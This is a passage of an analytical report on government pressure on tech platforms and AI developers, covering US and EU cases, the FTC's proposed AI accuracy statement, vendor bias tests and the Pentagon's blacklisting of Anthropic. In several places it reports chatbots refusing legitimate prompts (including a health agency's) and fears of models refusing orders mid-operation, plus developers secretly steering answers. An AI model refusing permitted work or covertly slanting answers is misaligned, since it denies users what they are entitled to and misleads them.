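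In a statement reproduced in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store* (Tsai, 2025), Apple attributed its decision to information from law enforcement about "safety risks". Apple did have a new reason to worry, because a gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas in September, after it had approved Eyes Up. But Apple told the developer of Eyes Up that the app had broken a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", which has little to do with the risk of violence.

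Tsai, a software developer, sees government pressure on technology companies as an old pattern. In 2011 a group of Democratic senators asked Apple to remove apps that warned drivers about drink-driving checkpoints. Apple first defended the apps as good for public safety, but banned them after senators criticised the company at a hearing.

The Facebook group's founder, Kassandra Rosado, and the company behind Eyes Up sued. In an April 2026 ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026), Judge Jorge Alonso found that Bondi and Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had probably violated the First Amendment. He gave three reasons to think Facebook and Apple had not acted on their own judgment: they had already reviewed the group and the app and allowed them, they reversed themselves immediately after officials contacted them, and the officials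 then took credit in public. The officials' boasting is weak evidence, since politicians claim credit for many things, but the earlier reviews are much stronger evidence. Among the group's thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments, Facebook had found only five that broke its rules, and it had told Rosado that these violations would not hurt the group.

In May the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois barred the officials from taking any action, "formal or informal", to pressure the two companies over the group or the app (*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). In November the government agreed to a permanent injunction, according to *VICTORY*, an announcement by FIRE, which represented the plaintiffs. But the judge could not order Facebook or Apple to restore anything, because what they carry is their own editorial choice. *The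 Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the government had therefore already won by sidelining two tools for many months.

ICEBlock's developer brought a separate case, *Aaron v. Bondi*, in which the government argues that Apple had its own reasons to remove the app. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case listed no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss as of mid-November 2026.

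### Voluntary codes and police referrals in Europe

European officials have often preferred to get companies to sign agreements. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to a voluntary code with the European Commission, promising to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. The companies knew that legislation might follow if they did too little.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018) that such agreements tend to expand. Officials threaten a law, and companies tighten their terms of service. Because a platform usually applies those terms worldwide, a promise to officials in Brussels can lead it to remove a post in Texas, whereas a European court order might affect only European users. Vague categories such as "hate speech" and "extremist material" then stretch to cover other speech,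 including political dissent. Harbath and Perault give an example from 2023 that fits her prediction. French and European officials suggested that they might shut down access to platforms during civil unrest, which could lead companies to delete more to stay online.

The companies responded to the code. When the Commission asked civil society groups to report posts and record what happened, the companies removed 28% of the reported posts in late 2016 and 70% about a year later. By 2022 the rate had fallen to 64%. These figures don't show whether the companies were removing more illegal speech or had become more willing to delete whatever the groups reported, because no court examined the posts.

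Police referral units raise the same difficulty. Officers look for terrorist propaganda online and report it to the platform, usually as a breach of the platform's own rules, and the company decides whether to remove it. Britain created such a unit in 2010, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, followed in 2015. By the end of 2017, Europol's unit had made about 45,000 referrals, and by its own count companies had removed 92% of the material. The officers may have chosen obvious propaganda, or the companies may have deleted nearly anything the police sent them, and an outsider would have to read the deleted posts to find out. Since 2022, European authorities have also been able to order platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour. A company can challenge such an order in court, but a referral gives it nothing to challenge because the decision to remove the material was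 its own.

### What carries over to AI models

An official who wants to change a chatbot's answers can apply pressure in much the same way. AI developers have policy staff who talk to government aides, and the developers want things from governments that are unrelated to any particular answer, as Facebook wanted its data agreement. Citron's point about worldwide rules may apply even more strongly to AI developers, since they often train one model for all their users, whereas a platform can hide a post in just one country.

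Pressure on AI models leaves less evidence than pressure on social media moderation did. When Facebook disabled her group, Rosado received a notice, knew what she had lost, and could prove that the company had previously approved of it. Europol could count its referrals and the posts that disappeared. If a developer trains its model to be gentler about a minister, the harsher answers are never written, so there are no removals to count and no author who could be notified or appeal. A user who gets the gentler answer has no reason to suspect that the model would have answered differently a month earlier. The developer knows about the change, but it also chose to comply.

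Facebook's demotion of posts is a closer comparison to changing a model's values, because neither requires deleting anything. But a demoted post still had an author, who might notice that fewer people were seeing it. On the other hand, outsiders can put the same question to a model a thousand times, and to an older version if the developer still offers it, whereas nobody could rerun Facebook's moderation decisions of 2021. A difference between two versions would show that the model had changed, but not whether an official had asked for the change.

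## Investigations, public demands and purchasing conditions in the United States

American officials have made many of their complaints and demands about chatbots' politics in public, but the companies' responses are mostly hidden. Congress and a state attorney general have opened inquiries, the White House has set conditions on federal contracts, and a consumer regulator has proposed guidance on what existing law requires.

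### The House inquiry into AI companies

In December 2024 Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee, which had spent two years investigating social media, published a staff report on AI called *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The committee's staff alleged that the Biden administration had tried to control what AI models could say by pressing developers to reduce bias and advance equity. In 2023 and 2024 the administration persuaded 16 companies to sign voluntary commitments, including one to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. That could mean checking that a hiring tool doesn't mark women down or training a chatbot to avoid conservative opinions about race and sex. The White House's emails to Facebook are much better evidence of pressure on speech than this commitment, because officials used them to complain about particular posts.

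In March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 companies to demand all their documents and communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the companies, which include Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir. Platformer calls these demands subpoenas, but the Benton Institute and Billy House (2025), in *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight*, describe them as letters. A company can refuse a letter without immediate penalty, but defying a subpoena can lead to a contempt vote like the one Jordan had scheduled against Mark Zuckerberg.

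The 16 recipients were exactly the 16 companies that had signed Biden's commitments. Elon Musk's xAI had not signed, which is a simpler explanation for its absence from the list than favouritism towards Musk, who was then working for Trump.

Jordan relied on Congress's power to gather information for legislation and did not accuse any company of breaking a law. He said he wanted to know how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies. A company would much rather be found to have been coerced than to have colluded, and it could help its case by calling the earlier pressure unwelcome and dropping any policy that seemed to result from it. Google later did roughly this with YouTube. None of the 16 companies appears to have published its reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them did the same with a model.

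Representative Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming, has introduced a bill that would impose legal consequences on federal employees who press AI companies to filter viewpoints or distort content, according to her office's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship*. Her office says the bill implements a March 2026 framework in which Trump called on Congress to stop the federal government from coercing AI providers for partisan reasons. Because it covers only federal employees, the bill would not stop state officials from applying the same kind of pressure.

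### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Trump last when asked to "rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism".

Bailey argued under consumer protection law that the companies presented their chatbots as tools that find facts and report them without distortion or bias. He considered the ranking distorted, so he said the companies might have deceived their customers in Missouri. This argument works only if the companies promised undistorted facts and the ranking can be factually wrong. Bailey called the request "a straightforward historical question", but people who agree on everything a president said and did about antisemitism may still rank that president differently because they disagree about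 how much each thing matters.

He demanded "all documents" about suppressing or down-ranking any input to produce "a deliberately curated response". Platformer points out that this could cover practically every record of how a company trains a language model. In post-training, developers mainly teach a model to prefer some responses to others. To comply literally, a company would have to conduct an enormous search and hand over its trade secrets because of one answer.

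The Verge traced the complaint to a conservative website that had asked six chatbots the question. Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek had placed Trump first. Microsoft's Copilot had refused to rank the presidents, which is usually the cautious choice for a developer that fears officials, but Microsoft still received a letter. As far as a company could tell from the letters, only a higher ranking for Trump would have satisfied Bailey.

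Bailey had been one of the leading plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the case accusing the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts. He saw no inconsistency, since he described the chatbots' answers as "censorship targeted at our President". He sent no letter to xAI, although Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" that same week. He had no reason to complain about Grok if he was concerned only with how chatbots ranked Trump, but the omission is hard to explain if he was concerned with antisemitism, as his letters suggested.

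The law professor Genevieve Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law does not entitle him to threaten enforcement to change how companies' products rank a president. The companies could have made this objection publicly, but OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or didn't answer. Bailey left within weeks for a senior post at the FBI, and his threat never led to a lawsuit. Nobody has shown that any of the four companies changed a model because of the threat, but the companies gave other attorneys general no reason to expect resistance to such a letter.

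### The "woke AI" order

Two weeks after Bailey's letters, on 23 July 2025, Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

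The administration argues that the order forbids imposed ideology and imposes none itself. Its best example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 drew people of various races when users asked for pictures of America's founders and of German soldiers from the 1940s. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. A government department has good reason to avoid a product that makes such historical errors. The order also leaves users free to ask for a progressive argument, and it lets a developer comply by disclosing its judgments, for example by publishing the system prompt. Trump wrote in the order that the federal government should be reluctant to regulate how privately sold models work. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three campaigning groups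 that object to much of the administration's AI policy, concede that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys for itself.

They object to what officials count as ideology. The order names "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", which are all ideas that the American right dislikes, and none that the left dislikes. If a federal employee asks whether racism affects sentencing in American courts, a model that sets out the studies finding that it does might satisfy the first principle but look suspect under the second. The developer can't be sure how an agency would judge the answer, but it knows that this administration is more likely to notice a left-leaning bias than a right-leaning one. "Neutral" then comes to mean whatever officials are unlikely to complain about, even if nobody in the government intended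 that.

The guidance that implements the order is milder than the order's title suggests. The White House budget office issued it on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may ask for more where they need it, such as details of system prompts or the results of bias tests. The guidance contains no list of approved answers and no minimum score for neutrality. Vendors therefore don't have to follow an official line on any subject, but each agency has to decide what counts as a violation. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the terms and fails to put things right can lose the contract and be charged for removing its model.

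A condition that binds only federal purchases can still change the model that everyone else uses. Developers often train one model for all their customers, so the cheapest way to satisfy a federal buyer on political questions may be to train that model to meet the condition and keep one set of tests. In some cases, it is cheaper to write a separate system prompt for federal users. OpenAI and Anthropic already offered versions of their products for government. A system prompt can change a model's tone and its willingness to give opinions, but it is less dependable against tendencies that training has made strong. Demands that are harder to meet with a prompt are therefore more likely to change the model the public uses too.

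The contracts matter to developers for more than the revenue. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In August OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a nominal $1, a price that brings in almost no revenue but gives them a place in the federal market. A company would lose that place if officials declared its model biased, and private customers would hear about it too. Developers therefore have a motive to adjust the models they sell to the public, though none is known to have retrained one because of the order.

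### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

On 1 July 2026, a year after Bailey's letters, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed guidance that applied his theory at the national level. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the proposed guidance, a developer may be deceiving its customers if it secretly steers a model toward ideological aims. The FTC (2026) said it wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The commission, which had no Democrats left, approved the proposal 2–0.

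In a December 2025 order, Trump had told the agency to produce such a statement, explaining when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". He had in mind Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which the administration thought might make developers falsify results to avoid liability. Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised a previous FTC chair, thinks the commission barely tried to make this part of the case. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) observes that a company could obey both federal and Colorado law by telling users that it had complied with Colorado's.

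The FTC developed its deception theory more fully. A deceptive practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. The commission argues that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their models try to give the best answer they can, and that users rely on this promise. TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) quotes the draft's claim that truth and accuracy are often "implicit objectives" in what people ask of AI. Under this theory, a company breaks its promise if it trains its model to serve some other aim without disclosing it. The draft's example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), the commission does not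 treat hallucinations as deceptive unless a company misrepresents how common they are.

Moriarty reads the theory narrowly. He argues that the FTC would police companies' claims about their models but not the models' answers, so a developer could sell a thoroughly "woke" chatbot as long as it did not claim or imply otherwise. That is a fair reading of the legal reasoning, but the commission also holds that developers imply neutrality simply by selling a tool that answers questions. On that view, almost every developer has already promised neutrality, and officials will have to examine a model's answers to determine whether its developer has broken that promise.

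The FTC offers little evidence that users expect neutrality. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency cites a Forbes column for the claim that over 90% of users don't check AI answers further. If that is right, people rely heavily on chatbots, but they may still assume that each one has a slant, as many newspaper readers do. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data on whether users expect neutrality. They add that xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered" while Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", so customers already have some reason to expect different things.

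#### Disclosure as a way to comply

A developer can avoid liability by telling users what its model is designed to do. The commission wants the disclosure to be prominent enough to change what people expect, and more prominent and persistent the further the model departs from those expectations. Neither a line in the terms of service nor a single notice that later advertising contradicts is enough. This standard is much higher than the purchasing order's. A published system prompt may satisfy a federal contracting officer who knows where to look, but few people who use a chatbot for homework will read one.

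It is also unclear what the disclosure should contain. Arnold & Porter ask whether it would be enough to state that a model is designed to comply with anti-discrimination law. Adam Thierer and Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubt that the FTC could prove deception when most chatbots already carry disclaimers. The three campaigning groups support making companies publish facts, such as an existing system prompt, but object that a company required to announce its "ideological objectives" is being made to declare a political motive it may not accept it has. For example, a developer may regard training its model to avoid racial stereotypes as part of making it accurate, but under the FTC's approach it might have to describe that training as a departure from accuracy.

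This worry has some basis. The Reuters article *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that, in the FTC's view, training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers could itself breach Section 5. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Michael Lawler, a Republican, asked the FTC to exempt efforts to prevent discrimination.

#### Whether the statement invites jawboning

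The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the commission to adopt the statement "in full". The group argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to treat liberal values as neutral truths, which a reasonable consumer would not expect. Several organisations that usually favour light regulation disagreed. Scholars at the libertarian Cato Institute said that a model's accuracy and performance are largely subjective, and that the commission was wrong to judge them as it judges medical claims for dietary supplements. Critics across the political spectrum feared that Trump and his successors could use the policy to reshape models to their own taste.

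Public Knowledge and its partners call this "textbook jawboning". They argue that a policy statement has no legal force, but that an investigation is expensive, and a company may change its model to avoid one even if it would win in court. The commission admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". The groups point to another agency, the Federal Communications Commission, which published internet principles in 2005 and said that it was not adopting rules. Three years later the agency tried to enforce them against the cable company Comcast, and in 2010 a court threw out its order. By then, internet providers had spent five years not knowing whether the principles bound them.

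The groups also argue that the FTC will enforce its policy selectively. The FTC has taken no action against xAI, although Musk has repeatedly intervened in Grok's answers. The administration, meanwhile, has called Anthropic "woke" and, in a separate dispute about military use, ordered agencies to stop using its products. CyberScoop adds that the draft's footnotes mention Anthropic more than half a dozen times but never mention Musk's interventions. Some of those footnotes only cite Anthropic's advertising or its research on how people use Claude. The groups also point out that xAI won a $200 million defence contract soon after the MechaHitler episode, but this proves little because Anthropic won one of the same size at the same time. The omission of Musk's interventions from the footnotes is hard to explain, because they are the best-documented American example of the conduct the FTC says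 it wants to stop.

The groups' suggestion that an earlier FTC campaign worked is less convincing. They write that the commission asked the public for complaints about social media censorship in 2025 and that Meta "later" loosened its rules on hateful speech. Meta had announced those changes in January 2025, a month before the FTC asked, so the request can't have prompted them, though Meta may well have been anticipating the new administration.

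The FTC's theory would also apply to developers that quietly yield to pressure from officials, which its critics could welcome. A developer that trained its model to be gentler about a president because officials had complained, without telling users, would be steering it toward an aim that users had not asked for and did not know about. The commission says that complying with a state law does not excuse undisclosed steering, so complying with an official's private wish should be an even weaker excuse. It is unclear whether this FTC would bring such a case against a company that had softened its model's answers about Trump.

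The theory has not yet been tested. The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

### How the companies changed and tested their models

While officials were making these demands, several developers announced that their models had become more politically balanced, beginning with Meta. On releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta wrote that leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics and blamed the text available on the internet. In Meta's own tests, Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as its predecessor, at a rate Meta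 described as comparable to Grok's. Meta did not publish the prompts, so outsiders could not repeat the test. Grok is also an odd standard of balance, though Meta may have wanted to reassure people who considered it the only fair chatbot.

OpenAI published a more detailed evaluation in October 2025. Its staff wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from a heated liberal wording to a heated conservative one. Another language model graded ChatGPT's answers for five faults: stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's view, dismissing it, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0, for no bias, to 1. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones and stayed close to objective on calmly worded questions. Their answers were more biased when the wording was heated, especially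 when it was liberal.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any political bias. The figure would be tiny even if the model handled politics badly, because most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, code and cover letters, where political bias can hardly arise.

Anthropic followed in November with a test that used pairs of requests. A tester might ask a model to argue for the Republican position on health care and then, in the same words, for the Democratic one. A model that writes a polished essay for one side and a few bullet points for the other is not even-handed, even if each answer looks acceptable alone. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and had Claude grade the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5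 in 89%, and Llama 4 in 66%.

Llama 4's poor result is consistent with Meta's claims, because Meta had measured refusals and strong opinions, and a model can avoid both while still writing a better essay for one side. The small differences among the top four models mean little, especially because Anthropic, one of the competitors, supplied the grader. Anthropic checked its results with other graders, including GPT-5, and published the prompts so others could run the test. It has reported the same kind of test in the technical documents for later models, beginning with Claude Opus 4.5.

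The order of events is consistent with the companies responding to pressure, but doesn't show that they were. Meta's announcement came three weeks after Jordan's letters, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests between the "woke AI" order and the guidance implementing it. But new models appear every few months and officials complain nearly as often, so almost any release will closely follow some complaint. Meta's announcement also came before the order, so the order cannot have prompted it.

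The companies give other reasons. Meta said it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. OpenAI said people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, and will do so only if they trust it to be objective. In February 2025 it revised its behaviour specification to put more weight on intellectual freedom. It told TechCrunch that the change reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control, and denied trying to appease Trump. Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to find Claude fair. These reasons are plausible, since a company that offends half the country loses customers, but a company that had acted out of fear would give the same ones.

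In Anthropic's case, the evidence is somewhat better than timing alone. In October 2025, after the White House's AI adviser David Sacks had publicly attacked the company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, issued a statement defending its record with the administration. He rejected the charge that Claude was unusually biased and cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that had rated it less biased than most rivals. Anthropic published its detailed test three weeks later. Criticism from officials very probably influenced what Anthropic published about Claude's politics. Whether it influenced Claude's training is much less clear, because Anthropic says it had been training the model to be even-handed since early 2024, when Biden was president.

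## Blacklisting and release reviews: Anthropic and the US government

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused a demand the Defense Department had been making in private for months. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic would not allow two such uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Within a week the government had moved to exclude the company from federal business. Anthropic sued, and the government filed its emails and memoranda in court, so outsiders know far more about this negotiation than about most. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out much of the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

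### How the negotiation failed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the one for the public. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two uses in dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those limits were in force, after vetting the company for 18 months.

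In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the military's AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up all but two, which concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft clauses about those two until early March 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict what the law allows. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

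Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The threats implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, but also that the military needed it.

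Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*.

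The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day, relying on two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found this difficult to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a "hostile" company and an unacceptable threat.

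Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries. These estimates come from a party to the lawsuit, but agencies including the Treasury and the State Department did begin cutting off Claude within days. Refusing also brought Anthropic some benefits with the public, which a developer that sold only to governments would not have had. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), an early ruling in the dispute, quotes Amodei telling employees that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Anthropic had reached second place in the app store.

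### The contract and the model's training

The Pentagon promised to follow Anthropic's usage policy, but Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or directly see how the military used Claude. Claude Gov included a monitoring program that scored prompts for risk, but the program could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. If an officer had asked Claude to search Americans' private records, the request would have breached the contract, but the policy would not have stopped it, and whether Claude refused would have depended on its training.

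The evidence of pressure on the contract is very strong, because a named official set a deadline, threatened a penalty and then imposed it. The evidence of pressure on Claude's training is much weaker. Lin's account doesn't show any official asking Anthropic to retrain the model. In his January memorandum, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints", and his ultimatum was about a contract clause. Anthropic argued in court that the government may not coerce a company into rewriting its code, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) agreed, but rewriting code is a larger demand than the one in the documents.

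The closest thing to a request about Claude's behaviour came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. This looks like normal customer service. An agency that studies diseases presumably has good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming coming from a member of the public. Nobody is known to have threatened Anthropic over the refusals.

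Training became much more important once the dispute reached court. Michael had first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot reach a model after delivery, and that the model stays the same until the customer replaces it. The government offered no evidence against this and instead argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

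Lin pointed out that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed this worry, since Anthropic could still have trained its next model however it liked. The new argument is more threatening to developers than the original demand. A company can quickly give up a contractual restriction, but if officials distrust its models because of its opinions about war, it may have to change how it trains them, or at least stop publishing those opinions.

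The Pentagon's other suppliers may already be changing their models' behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported early deployments of "military-tuned" models. Companies ordinarily tune products for their buyers, and "military-tuned" could mean anything from teaching a model military vocabulary to removing refusals.

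### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. On 26 March, in San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under one of the two laws. She didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported that she called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government.

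On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. The judges thought that one company's financial losses mattered less than forcing the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was legal, and called the questions "novel and difficult". They also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

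Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, favoured Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin read it as covering secret acts, not a company's open insistence on its terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required safeguards. She saw no evidence that he had considered milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assigned that task to its intelligence chief.

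Lin also held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Hegseth first raised the designation after the dispute became public, and the measures came the day after Amodei's statement. The best evidence is Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

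EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that Judge Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. This matters most to companies that refuse quietly. Lin counted both Anthropic's public and private explanations of its limits as speech, but a company that had never criticised the Pentagon in public would find it much harder to prove that officials had punished it for its speech rather than just for refusing.

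The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies its use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. If so, Anthropic's free-speech claim depends on whether the refusal itself was protected, which Lin did not decide.

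Both courts may be largely right about the cause, because they were judging different measures. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, so its refusal must have mattered. The refusal is also enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the army should have to stop buying software from Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded to Lin that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors, though he never withdrew it.

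Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception and thought the majority's reading would leave Anthropic's replacement with this choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals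 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), so only one of the two designations stood.

### Whether the Pentagon can inspect what it buys

The government's best argument is that it cannot know what is inside a language model. At a hearing in July, its lawyers called such models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. Judge Neomi Rao had said in May, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A model might answer ten thousand test prompts properly and still refuse an order in a situation the testers had not imagined. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s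 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon also cannot simply keep a version it has tested, because it needs better models as they appear and, the majority wrote, could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

Two incidents had made officials more suspicious. In December, Anthropic's leaders offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them when it needed one. They may have meant to show flexibility, but Michael saw the offer as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations, and few commanders would want to call Anthropic during an attack. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection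 to that use.

Anthropic responds that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude, and that the Pentagon decides when to install one. The government also conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The opacity of these models is therefore a reason to be careful with all of them, and only distrust of Anthropic's leaders sets Claude apart. That distrust may be a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. But acting on it rewards secrecy, because a developer that announces what it won't allow will look less trustworthy than one that says nothing and trains its model to refuse the same things.

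The government's later conduct also makes its fear harder to believe. In April, while the government was defending the blacklisting in court, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### Reviews before release

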